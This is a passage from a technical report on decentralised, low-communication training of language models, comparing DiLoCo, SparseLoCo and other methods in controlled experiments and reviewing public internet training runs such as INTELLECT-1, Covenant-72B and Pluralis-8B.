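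Weight updates are also very easy to compress. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99 per cent of weights are unchanged after a reinforcement learning step once the trainer rounds them to BF16, the 16-bit format that models commonly use. This happens because each step changes the weights very little. Near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0001 apart, so a change of 0.000001 disappears in the rounding. The trainer keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which small changes add up until they are large enough to change the rounded value.

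The trainer therefore has to send only the few weights that have visibly changed, and each receiver ends up with exactly the same model as if it had downloaded the whole file. Top-k compression of gradients, by contrast, discards information and has to make up for it later. Miahi and Belilovsky cut this traffic by a factor of more than 100, and *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports a similar reduction. Sending the 8-billion-parameter model's update would then take about 20 seconds instead of 36 minutes. Miahi and Belilovsky also applied the principle to several trainers working together, which exchanged over 17 times less data than with DiLoCo.

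Reinforcement learning requires a model that someone has already pretrained, and the machines that generate outputs need enough memory to hold its weights. A model with 8 billion parameters fits on one RTX 5090, but DeepSeek-V3 in 16-bit form would need dozens of them. Volunteers with gaming cards could therefore do much of the work to improve a small, openly released model with little coordination, but for the largest models they would again need to split the layers between homes.

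## Controlled experiments on the loss of quality

Low-communication training reduces traffic by letting replicas diverge, leaving out parts of their updates, or merging slightly outdated updates. Any of these could make the finished model worse than one trained conventionally. Organisers of public runs rarely measure the difference, because few can afford to train a large model a second time in a data centre. Researchers therefore compare the two methods on smaller models. They train the same model with each method on the same number of tokens, then measure the loss on text not used in training.

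These experiments suggest that, for models with billions of parameters and up to about eight replicas, the loss of quality is equivalent to losing between zero and a few tens of per cent of the compute. They provide very little evidence about hundreds or thousands of replicas.

### Converting loss into compute

A 1 per cent difference in loss sounds trivial, but it takes a lot of computing power to lower loss by 1 per cent. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, fitted a curve to ordinary training runs in which each model learned from 20 tokens per parameter:

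loss ≈ 18.1 × parameters^(−0.0953)

With 20 tokens per parameter, the compute is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², where N is the number of parameters. Lowering the loss by 1 per cent therefore takes about 11 per cent more parameters and 23 per cent more compute. The general conversion is

compute penalty ≈ (loss with the new method ÷ loss with ordinary training)^21

where 21 is 2 ÷ 0.0953. The curve comes from models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters and a single dataset, so the conversion is only approximate for other experiments. It does put their results on one scale.

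### The first DiLoCo tests

In the original 2023 experiments, DiLoCo appeared to beat ordinary training. Douillard and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps and then continued for another 64,000 steps, or the equivalent, by several methods:

| Method | Compute and data | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Ordinary training, batch 8 times larger | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
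| DiLoCo, 8 replicas, synchronising every 500 steps | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| Ordinary training, 8 times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

The fairest comparison is between the runs in the second and third rows, which used the same compute and took the same time. DiLoCo's perplexity was 1.8 per cent lower. However, the team tuned only DiLoCo's outer optimiser and left the inner training settings unchanged, although a much larger batch usually needs a different learning rate. Charles and colleagues later found that ordinary training gets worse quickly when the batch is too large for the model, while DiLoCo tolerates large batches well. The comparison therefore probably overstates DiLoCo's advantage.

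The same experiments gave early evidence that adding replicas can improve a model very little. Going from 8 replicas to 64 lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96, although the 64 replicas together processed eight times as much text. Ordinary training would also have wasted some of that extra compute, because each replica took a fixed number of steps and the combined batch became very large. The result therefore doesn't isolate the effect of infrequent communication.

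Replicas that each trained on a different kind of text did about as well as replicas that all trained on a random mixture (15.02 against 15.08 with eight replicas). This result is more clearly encouraging for decentralised training, because it means participants don't need identical data.

### Model size and number of replicas

Charles and colleagues, who work at Google and Google DeepMind, ran the most careful comparison. They trained models of seven sizes, up to 2.4 billion parameters, both in the ordinary way and with DiLoCo on 1, 2, 4 and 8 replicas that synchronised every 30 steps. For every combination they searched over learning rates and batch sizes, and widened the search whenever the best setting was at the edge of the range tested, so both methods were close to their best. For two larger models, with 4 and 10 billion parameters, a full search would have taken too much compute,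 so they predicted good settings from the smaller models.

The table gives DiLoCo's loss relative to ordinary training for selected sizes. The last column expresses the gap for eight replicas as extra compute.

| Parameters | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas | Extra compute, 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% | about 120% |
| 180 million | −0.2% | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% | about 60% |
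| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% | about 40% |
| 1.3 billion | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% | about 30% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% | about 25% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested | – |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested | – |

Model quality falls as the number of replicas grows, but the loss is smaller for larger models. Training with two replicas slightly outperformed ordinary training at 2.4, 4 and 10 billion parameters.

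DiLoCo can beat ordinary training while communicating less because it adds a momentum step every 30 steps. DiLoCo with one replica is ordinary training plus this step. It saves no communication, but it improves the model at every size, as the first column shows. A data centre could add the same step, which makes DiLoCo with one replica the better data-centre method. Compared with it, eight replicas need about 36 per cent more compute at 2.4 billion parameters, rather than the 25 per cent measured against ordinary training.

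It is less certain that the penalty keeps shrinking as models grow. Charles and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each number of replicas, and these curves imply that four replicas should match ordinary training at roughly 4 billion parameters, and eight replicas at roughly 10 billion. But four replicas remained behind by 0.26 per cent at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.27 per cent at 4 billion and 0.29 per cent at 10 billion. The predicted settings may have suited DiLoCo less well than fully tuned ones, and a gap this small is equivalent to a difference of only about 6 per cent in compute. Still, the largest models in the study provide no evidence that the penalty keeps shrinking.

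The researchers also varied the interval between synchronisations from 1 step to 300. Synchronising at every step gave the worst results. Among the longer intervals, loss rose as the interval grew, but more slowly in larger models. In a separate test they trained models on up to 16 times the usual amount of text, with up to four replicas, and the ranking of the methods hardly changed. The penalty does not build up with longer training, which matters because developers often train small models for this long to make them cheaper to run.

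### Longer intervals and compressed messages

An interval of 30 steps is too short for home connections, and Charles and colleagues did not compress the updates. Sarfi and colleagues tested more demanding conditions with SparseLoCo, which sends only the largest entries of each update. Their main model had 512 million parameters and was trained on about 10 billion tokens. Ordinary training reached a loss of 2.69. The table shows the losses for DiLoCo and for SparseLoCo, using whichever message size worked best in each case.

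| Steps between synchronisations | Method | 8 replicas | 16 replicas | 32 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | DiLoCo | 2.76 | 2.77 | 2.82 |
| 15 | SparseLoCo | 2.70 | 2.74 | 2.77 |
| 50 | DiLoCo | 2.81 | 2.87 | 2.93 |
| 50 | SparseLoCo | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.88 |
| 100 | DiLoCo | 2.87 | 2.94 | 3.05 |
| 100 | SparseLoCo | 2.82 | 2.88 | 3.02 |

SparseLoCo did better than DiLoCo in every setting, but adding replicas raised its loss about as much. Going from 8 replicas to 32 raised the loss by 0.07, 0.10 and 0.20 at the three intervals, compared with 0.06, 0.12 and 0.18 for DiLoCo. With both methods, adding replicas did more harm at longer intervals.

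With 32 replicas and 100 steps between synchronisations (the bottom right corner of the table), both methods did worse than a much smaller model trained in the ordinary way. Sarfi and colleagues trained that model, which has 178 million parameters, to a loss of 2.91 with about an eighth of the compute.

These runs were short, which probably exaggerates the problem. The eight-replica runs lasted about 2,445 steps, so those that synchronised every 100 steps did so only 24 times, whereas a frontier model trains for hundreds of thousands of steps. The gap with ordinary training was also much smaller for larger models. With 16 replicas synchronising every 50 steps, DiLoCo's loss was 6.7 per cent above ordinary training's at 512 million parameters but only 1.3 per cent above it at 2 billion. For SparseLoCo the gap fell from 4.1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, the latter equivalent to about 20 per cent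 in extra compute.

The team's longest interval was 250 steps, which they tested on twice the usual amount of text. DiLoCo reached 2.77 and SparseLoCo at best 2.73, both worse than the 2.69 that ordinary training reached with half the text. At this size and interval, doubling the compute did not make up for the reduced communication.

SparseLoCo's theoretical 30,000-fold traffic saving depends on sending only 3 per cent of the entries at this interval. In the test, messages that sparse gave a loss of 2.97, worse than the 178-million-parameter model achieved with a sixteenth of the compute. Good results required sending at least a quarter of the entries. At that density, the total saving would be closer to 6,000-fold, and communication for a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take about ten months over home connections instead of the two months possible at 3 per cent. Larger models may tolerate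 sparser messages at long intervals, but these experiments did not test that.

Other tests showed which parts of the method matter. Sending randomly chosen entries instead of the largest ones raised the loss from 2.70 to 2.98. Rounding the values to 2 bits did no measurable harm, which Sarfi and colleagues attribute to error feedback, the memory of unsent changes. In Google's Decoupled DiLoCo system, compressing full updates to 4 bits raised the loss by only 0.09 per cent, but compressing them to 2 bits raised it by 32 per cent. Savings from one algorithm therefore don't automatically carry over to another.

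SparseLoCo also worked on a small mixture-of-experts model, which has 645 million parameters and uses 273 million of them for each token. The model's loss was 2.741 with SparseLoCo, 2.739 with ordinary training and 2.803 with DiLoCo.

### Uneven and unreliable machines

The experiments so far assume replicas that work at the same speed and never fail. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* compares ordinary training with eight learners that don't wait for one another. Each learner exchanged one of 24 model fragments per step, so a given fragment synchronised every 24 steps. The team measured quality with average scores on seven text tests and seven image tests:

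| Parameters | Tokens | Text, ordinary | Text, decoupled | Images, ordinary | Images, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

The text scores support the team's conclusion that its method matches ordinary training at every size. But the decoupled models had lower average image scores at all three sizes, and the 5-billion-parameter one did worse on every image test.

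Average test scores are also an imprecise measure. Between the smallest and largest models in the table, compute rises about 24-fold and the text average rises by 12.7 points, so each point corresponds to nearly 30 per cent more compute. Differences of a few tenths of a point can't reveal the 25 per cent penalty that Charles and colleagues' results would predict for eight replicas of a model this size. The scores rule out a large penalty but not a moderate one, so the two studies are consistent.

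Longer training helped the decoupled version. When the team trained the 2-billion-parameter model on up to 1.3 trillion tokens, 50 times the original amount, the decoupled version finished slightly ahead on both text (64.9 against 64.5) and images (52.1 against 50.6). Simulated hardware failures did little damage. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens had the same text average, 69.8, without failures as with failures equivalent to those of a system with 1.2 million chips.

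Doubling the number of learners from 8 to 16 left the text average almost unchanged but lowered the image average from 37.6 to 33.6. One cause of such losses, the team found, is that different learners' updates point in nearly unrelated directions, so they partly cancel out when averaged. If M updates of equal length are at right angles to one another, their average is shorter by a factor of √M, which is 4 for 16 learners and 100 for 10,000. The team therefore averaged the lengths and the directions separately, and gave the merged update the average length. With 16 learners, this raised the image average from 28.2 to 33.6. Some of the replica penalty in earlier studies may therefore come from poor merging and be avoidable, although correcting the merged update's length doesn't make the learners' updates point the same way.

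Google's Decoupled DiLoCo paper cites a 2025 study by Acker and colleagues in which a version of DiLoCo did worse than ordinary training, and further training after the first phase did not close the gap. The paper's own models did about as well as ordinary ones after such further training, though individual scores varied widely. The decoupled model scored 35.4 against the ordinary model's 23.8 on a mathematics test, and 18.6 against 21.4 on a test of general knowledge.

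#### How many machines must take part

Merging too few updates at a time lowers model quality. In Google's mixed-hardware experiment, the image average was 37.6 when the syncer waited for every learner, 25.7 when it waited for only one, and 37.0 with the short waiting period.

Avraham and colleagues found a similar limit when they tested the system behind Pluralis-8B on a model with 1 billion parameters. Hardware differences of up to 10 to 1, far larger than the speed difference between Google's chips, did not harm training. Training got worse only when fewer than about 85 per cent of the machines took part in the weight averaging, and it recovered fully once the system removed the failing machines.

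Slow machines therefore seem to be less of a problem than machines that stay in the run but fail to exchange their weights. An organiser can monitor volunteers' machines and remove those that fail, but this requires some central management. The test used a model about an eighth the size of Pluralis-8B, and the 85 per cent limit may differ for larger models or other averaging schedules.

### Extrapolating to 10,000 replicas

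Any loss of efficiency adds to the number of chips that an organiser has to assemble, so the size of the penalty at large scale matters for compute monitoring. Epoch AI made a simple estimate from Charles and colleagues' results. It takes the cost of going from 1 replica to 8 as a factor of 1.5 in compute and assumes that every further eightfold increase costs the same factor again. Since 10,000 is 8 multiplied by itself 4.43 times (log₈ 10,000 ≈ 4.43), the penalty would be

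1.5^4.43 ≈ 6

A run with 10,000 replicas would then need six times as much compute as a centralised run to produce an equally good model. Epoch AI itself calls this calculation naive and adds that a project could compensate by training for longer or using more machines.

The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. A factor of 1.5 is about right for Charles and colleagues' models with 550 million parameters, but their data support other values too:

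| Starting point | 8 replicas | 100 replicas | 10,000 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with 35 million parameters | 2.3× | 6× | 38× |
| Single curve fitted to all sizes | 1.6× | 3× | 9× |
| Epoch AI's figure | 1.5× | 2.5× | 6× |
| Models with 2.4 billion parameters | 1.4× | 2× | 4× |

Frontier models are much larger than 2.4 billion parameters, which favours the lowest row or something below it. But all four rows rest on the assumption that each doubling of the number of replicas carries the same penalty, and the data don't support that. At 2.4 billion parameters, the compute penalty was about 6 per cent for going from 1 replica to 2, 8 per cent for 2 to 4, and 19 per cent for 4 to 8. If every later doubling also added 19 per cent, the total penalty at 10,000 replicas would be a factor of about 8 instead of 4. If the penalty per doubling kept rising, the total would be higher still.

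Charles and colleagues tested four formulas by fitting them to the smaller models and predicting the losses at 2.4 billion parameters. The kind of power law that Epoch AI uses had the largest average error. In the most accurate formula, the penalty grows exponentially with the number of replicas. That formula would give absurd results with thousands of replicas, so it can't be right at that scale. The researchers leave the correct form as an open problem.

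Sarfi and colleagues' experiments partly test Epoch AI's power law beyond eight replicas. The power law implies that going from 8 replicas to 32 should increase the penalty by a factor of 1.3. In the 512-million-parameter model, DiLoCo's losses imply a factor of about 1.6 when synchronising every 15 steps, 2.4 every 50 steps and 3.6 every 100 steps. At 2 billion parameters, the power law instead overestimates the penalty. It implies a total penalty of 1.7 for 16 replicas, while the measured penalty was about 1.3 compared with ordinary training. A formula that ignores model size and the interval between synchronisations can't fit both results.

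Batch size is another difficulty. In Charles and colleagues' fit, the best total batch grows only with the 0.34th power of the number of replicas. With 10,000 replicas it would be 23 times larger than with one, so each replica's share would be more than 400 times smaller. Each replica would do less work per step and train on a noisier sample. Raising the total batch above this optimum would give each replica more work but reduce the model's quality.

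The figure of six is therefore a rough guess, and the true penalty could be several times higher or lower. None of these experiments used more than 64 replicas. The one that used 64 trained a model with 150 million parameters, and it did not separate the loss of quality caused by infrequent communication from the loss caused by a very large batch.

If 100 machines had to share each copy of a large model, a network of 10,000 home computers would have only 100 replicas, and Epoch AI's formula would give a penalty of about 2.5. Splitting the layers between homes has its own drawbacks, and the formula may not apply to systems like Pluralis's, which average weights instead of using DiLoCo. But 100 replicas is much closer to what researchers have tested, and a controlled experiment at that scale would be far more informative than further extrapolation from eight replicas.

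## Public runs over the internet on data-centre chips

The largest public pretraining runs have had at most 20 replicas working at once, so they don't show what would happen with thousands. They do test conditions that most controlled experiments leave out, including real internet links and contributors who join and leave with their machines during the run.

Two of these runs have detailed technical reports. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 10-billion-parameter model whose training Prime Intellect organised. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model seven times larger. Every participant in these two runs supplied at least one server with eight data-centre chips, although enthusiasts sometimes present such runs as the work of home computers.

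| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Completed or announced | November 2024 | March 2026 |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72.7 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | about 1.1 trillion |
| Training compute | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Hardware per participant | 8 H100s | at least 8 B200s |
| Most replicas at once | 14 | 20 |
| Who could join | approved contributors | anyone with competitive hardware |
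| Inner steps per synchronisation | 100 | 30 |
| Share of time spent computing | 83–96% | 94.5% |

At late-2026 prices, eight H100s cost roughly $200,000 to $250,000 and eight B200s cost $240,000 to $400,000, excluding the server. Eight B200s can draw 9.6 kilowatts, several times what a wall socket supplies.

### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 over 42 days in October and November 2024. Thirty companies and individual supporters provided servers in North America, Europe and Asia. The links between servers carried 500 Mbit/s to 4 Gbit/s, at least eight times a typical home upload speed.

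The run used DiLoCo with 100 inner steps and 8-bit pseudo-gradients, which together cut traffic 400-fold. Epoch AI sums up the resulting rhythm as 38 minutes of computing for every 7 of synchronising. The exact figure depended on how far apart the servers were:

| Location of servers | Median synchronisation time | Share of time computing | Chip utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication, for comparison | – | 100% | 43.3% |
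| United States | 1.7 minutes | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 6.4 minutes | 85.6% | 37.1% |
| Three continents | 7.8 minutes | 83.0% | 36.0% |

Spreading the servers over three continents therefore slowed training by about a sixth. Internet speeds also varied unpredictably, and some global synchronisations took twice the median time. The software kept measuring the links and changed the order in which servers passed data to one another to avoid the slowest links.

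The run started with 4 servers and grew to 14. Whenever a server joined, the others paused for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the model from another participant. The system removed any server that sent no signal for six seconds. It coped well with single departures, but when 4 of 12 servers disappeared at once, training became unstable and the team went back to a saved copy of the model. A network of volunteers would need to survive such losses more often.

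Home connections would have roughly halved the speed of the same run but not ruled it out. Each server sent nearly 20 GB per synchronisation, which would take a little over 40 minutes at 60 Mbit/s. Consumer hardware is a bigger obstacle. At three 32-bit values per parameter, a 10-billion-parameter model takes up 120 GB, almost four times the memory of an RTX 5090, and the card would also be nearly 40 times slower than eight H100s.

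#### What its scores showed

Jaghouar and colleagues compared INTELLECT-1 with models from 2023. INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where guessing earns 25 per cent. Meta's LLaMA-7B, trained on the same number of tokens, scored 35.1, and LLaMA-13B, trained with about 30 per cent more compute than INTELLECT-1, scored 46.9. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, INTELLECT-1 scored 72.3, below LLaMA-7B (78.2) and LLaMA-13B (81.1).

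The run produced a working model, roughly as good as a data-centre model trained with similar compute the previous year. On Epoch AI's composite score, INTELLECT-1 is level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small model from about the same time that used similar compute. Neither comparison isolates the effect of training over the internet, because the models differ in size and training data.

INTELLECT-1's chat version scored higher, at 49.9 on MMLU. The improvement came from a separate stage after the internet run, in which the developers used outputs from the much larger Llama 3.1 405B.

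### Two projects from 2025

Nous Research, another company that develops decentralised training, trained Consilience 40B on its Psyche network with approved participants. Lidin and colleagues tested a version with 40 billion parameters that had been trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. That training comes to about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly five times the compute of INTELLECT-1, but the model did worse than INTELLECT-1 on all seven tests. Its MMLU score of 24.2 was no better than guessing.

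The reason is unclear. Consilience used DeMo, an optimiser that synchronises after every step but sends heavily compressed messages, and it was trained on a different mixture of web text and code. Either choice could have hurt its scores. Neither Lidin and colleagues nor Epoch AI specifies the hardware of Consilience's nodes, so the run isn't evidence about consumer cards. It shows that using a lot of compute to train over the internet doesn't guarantee a good model.

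Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2* project used reinforcement learning to improve an existing model, QwQ-32B. According to Epoch AI, the project coordinated more than 800 nodes, and the machines that generated answers supplied four times as much compute as the machines that trained the model on those answers. Anyone could contribute, but the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up 64 GB at 16-bit precision, twice the memory of an RTX 5090. Prime Intellect trained the next model in the series, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

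### Covenant-72B

The company Covenant AI launched this run on 12 September 2025 on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in cryptocurrency. According to Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, anyone could take part without approval, but participants needed at least eight B200s or equivalent hardware to be competitive.

This requirement excluded nearly everyone. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, puts the rental price of such a server at about $50 an hour and argues that the run was open in its rules but not in practice. Cruz works on a competing system, but the total rental cost supports this argument. At the pace Lidin and colleagues report, the run's 6,190 rounds would take about three months, and one server would cost about $110,000 to rent for that long.

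BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) nevertheless credits the model to "anonymous miners on home internet connections". Lidin and colleagues use the phrase "commodity internet", which describes the links between participants and doesn't imply that the servers were in homes.

On average, 24.4 participants submitted an update in each round and the system accepted 16.9 of those updates, with a maximum of 20. At least 70 different participants contributed over the whole run. Twenty participants with eight B200s each would have 160 chips, equivalent to about 400 H100s.

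Every participant held a complete copy of the model, spread across its chips. The weights and the optimiser's two running statistics take up about 870 GB at 32 bits each, enough to fill 28 RTX 5090s. SparseLoCo's record of unsent changes takes another 290 GB. To save space, the software moved this record off the chips during training and swapped it with the optimiser's statistics when synchronising.

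#### From 290 GB to 2 GB

Without compression, each participant would have had to send a 32-bit number for each of the 72.7 billion parameters:

72.7 billion × 32 bits ≈ 291 GB

SparseLoCo instead divides the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each number takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, since 12 bits are enough to distinguish 4,096 positions. A block therefore shrinks from

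4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits

to

64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits

This makes the whole update 146 times smaller, at about 2 GB. Participants also synchronised only once every 30 steps, so they sent about 4,400 times less data than if they had exchanged full 32-bit gradients after each step.

Lidin and colleagues report 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication per round, with connections limited to 110 Mbit/s for uploads and 500 Mbit/s for downloads. At those speeds, uploading a 2 GB update takes about 145 seconds, and downloading as many as 19 updates from other participants takes about ten minutes. The 70-second figure is therefore possible only if much of the transfer overlapped with training or participants had faster connections than the stated limits. At those limits and without overlap, the share of time spent computing would fall below 70 per cent.

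The 94.5 per cent figure for time spent computing makes the run look more efficient than it probably was, because it doesn't measure how efficiently the chips worked during that time. With the standard settings, a participant processed about 11.8 million tokens in each 20-minute period. By the usual formula, that is 4.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or about 21 per cent of the rated speed of eight B200s. INTELLECT-1 achieved 36 to 41 per cent. Some participants in this run may have processed more than the standard amount.

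The same calculation gives about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for the whole network. Epoch AI's estimate, 9 × 10¹⁷, is more than twice the rated 16-bit speed of 160 B200s, so it is probably much too high.

#### How the system checked and paid strangers

A run open to strangers needs a way to distinguish useful updates from worthless or harmful ones. Covenant-72B used a scoring system called Gauntlet, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, had already tested on a 1.2-billion-parameter model. A program called a validator scores the participants. In the 2025 version, a round works as follows:

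1. Each participant trains on its assigned text and uploads its update to cloud storage within a short time window. The blockchain lists where to find the update.
2. The validator runs quick checks on many participants. It confirms that an update arrived on time and in the right format, and compares a few of the participant's weights with its own to see whether their models match. Each failure cuts one part of the participant's score by a quarter.
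3. For a few randomly chosen participants, the validator measures how useful the update is. It applies a small step of the update to the model and records how much the loss falls on a random sample of text.
4. It repeats the test on the text assigned to that participant. An honest participant's update should help more on the assigned text than on the random sample, whereas a copied update should show no such advantage.
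5. The system averages the updates of the highest-scoring participants, with equal weight for each.

The raw results of step 3 vary a lot from round to round, so the validator uses only the ranking of the participants it compared. It uses this ranking to update a long-term rating for each participant, much as online games rate their players. The final score is this rating multiplied by a measure of how consistently the participant has passed the other checks.

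Participants are paid in proportion to the square of the gap between their score and the lowest score. If three participants are 1, 2 and 4 points above the lowest, their shares are in the ratio 1 to 4 to 16, and the best of the three receives 76 per cent of what they earn together. This encourages an owner of several machines to combine them into one strong entry, and it favours large servers over small ones.

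Covenant-72B also rescaled updates relative to their median size, so that one participant couldn't dominate the average. It kept more participants active than it needed, so a replacement was usually ready when one left. Lidin and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that harmful behaviour could still go undetected, and that a bad update might enter the average before its sender's score fell.

The run was still partly centralised. The validator with the most cryptocurrency at stake kept the official copy of the model, and updates passed through storage run by Cloudflare. Covenant AI reports that this validator sometimes ran out of memory because the model was so large, which could leave participants out of sync with one another.

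#### Scores against centrally trained models

Lidin and colleagues compared the finished model with models from earlier internet runs and with two models of similar size trained in data centres, LLM360's K2 and Meta's Llama 2 70B. ARC and OpenBookQA consist of science questions, and PIQA, HellaSwag and WinoGrande test common sense. The prompts included no worked examples, so INTELLECT-1's MMLU score is lower here than in its own report.

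| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72.7 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Compute, 10²³ FLOP | 0.6 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 8.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.8 | 55.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
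| PIQA | 77.4 | 76.1 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 43.8 | 35.2 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| Average | 57.7 | 49.0 | 69.6 | 69.3 | 71.3 |

Covenant-72B was about as good as K2, which used roughly 14 per cent more compute, and slightly worse than Llama 2 70B, which used 75 per cent more. This result is much stronger evidence than INTELLECT-1 provided, and it shows that about 20 well-equipped participants can train a 70-billion-parameter model over the internet without an obvious collapse in quality.

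The comparison is weaker evidence that training over the internet lost nothing, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and developers have since learned to select much better training text. Lidin and colleagues say their model fell behind on some tests mainly because of differences in data and training recipe, but those differences could also explain why it did well on others. Its lead on MMLU came entirely from a short final phase on 14 billion tokens of higher-quality text, including instructions, code and mathematics. Before that phase it scored 62.5, below both data-centre models.

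A later Bittensor model shows how much scores can depend on such choices. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes an 8.6-billion-parameter model from August 2026 that beat Covenant-72B on 10 of 11 tests, averaging 62.3 against 57.6. Participants worked separately, each trying to improve the current best version and replacing it if the new version was measurably better. The developers don't name the training data or report whether it contained test questions. Still, if a model with an eighth of the parameters can score higher, benchmark scores are a poor way to measure how much is lost by communicating over the internet.

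Sarfi and colleagues say that a matched data-centre run on the same text was not practically feasible, so there is none to compare with Covenant-72B. Their small experiments give some reason to expect a higher loss than ordinary training would produce. Covenant-72B sent 1.6 per cent of the entries in each update. A 512-million-parameter model trained with equally sparse updates, 16 replicas and 50 steps between synchronisations had a loss of 2.92, against 2.69 with ordinary training. Covenant-72B synchronised more often and was far larger, both of which should reduce the gap, but nobody has measured by how much.

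The earlier Gauntlet test did compare its 1.2-billion-parameter model with a conventionally trained version. Both scored 51.0 on HellaSwag, and they were within half a point of each other on two other benchmarks. But participants chose how much text to process, and the total was between 100 and 200 billion tokens, against 120 billion for the conventional run. The internet version may therefore have needed considerably more data for the same result. Covenant-72B's token count is also an estimate, because the organisers saw participants' updates but not the text they processed.

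In *ImportAI 449*, Anthropic co-founder Clark calls the model a meaningful achievement for distributed training but says it would have been standard in 2023 or 2024. He also contrasts the roughly 160 chips used to train it with the tens to hundreds of thousands that frontier developers use.

### Larger models since March 2026

As of early December 2026, Covenant-72B appears to be the largest completed internet pretraining run by compute. Several projects have announced models with more parameters, but a larger model can still have used less compute if it has barely been trained.

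Orion-100B, from the company Macrocosmos, is the best documented of these runs. Macrocosmos split the model's 100 billion parameters into 16 stages and ran three copies of each stage, with each copy on one A100, an older data-centre chip. The 48 chips were in five American data centres, with median upload speeds of 856 Mbit/s. Training ran at about 65 per cent of the speed of an equivalent data-centre system, which is impressive for a model split across the internet. But Macrocosmos stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money. The run used about 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/700 of the compute used to train Covenant-72B. At the same speed, Orion-100B would need nearly five years to process as much text as Covenant-72B did.

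Other announcements come with less evidence. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports a May 2026 demonstration of a 176-billion-parameter model on four internet-connected nodes but gives no token count. DiLoCoX-107B, which the blockchain company 0G promotes as a larger predecessor of Covenant-72B, was a short proof of concept over a simulated 1 Gbit/s link.

Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026 after a dispute over who controlled the network. According to BlockEden.xyz, other participants restarted Covenant AI's projects from the published code, and the group that took over planned a trillion-parameter run for May. That summer the group released a much smaller model, Teutonic-I. Pluralis-8B, which Avraham and colleagues trained mostly on consumer cards, used about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, or 5 per cent of Covenant-72B's total.

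## A public run on consumer graphics cards

Pluralis-8B used far less compute than Covenant-72B, but each machine needed only one graphics card, while each Covenant-72B participant needed eight data-centre chips. Pluralis Research trained the 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of educational web text from 14 May to 23 June 2026, using its training system, Agora. Avraham and colleagues put the training compute at 3.08 × 10²² FLOP, about half that of INTELLECT-1. The usual formula gives 2.6 × 10²² because it leaves out some of the arithmetic, such as comparing each token with the ones before it.

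Outside contributors supplied 330 machines belonging to 176 different operators. About 60 took part at any one time. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and training continued throughout.

The run shows that people can jointly train a model that none of their cards could train alone. It is much weaker evidence that home computers can do this, because Pluralis's own machines probably did about three-quarters of the arithmetic and many of the contributors' machines seem to have been servers.

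### The seven stages and who ran them

Pluralis divided the model's 32 transformer blocks (its main repeating layers) into seven pipeline stages and kept the first and last for itself:

| | First stage | Each of five middle stages | Last stage | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer blocks | 6 | 4 | 6 | 32 |
| Pluralis's machines | 8 | 4 | 16 | 44 |
| Contributors' machines | 0 | about 12 | 0 | about 60 |
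| Rated speed, trillion FLOP per second | 4,030 | 5,345–5,711 | 8,061 | 39,749 |
| Share of time the cards were active | 87% | 42–50% | 81% | 54% |
| Utilisation | 39% | 19–22% | 36% | 24% |

The last stage needed the most computing power because it also scores every word in the vocabulary and calculates the loss.

Programs called trainers, which don't need a graphics card, passed the text through the stages:

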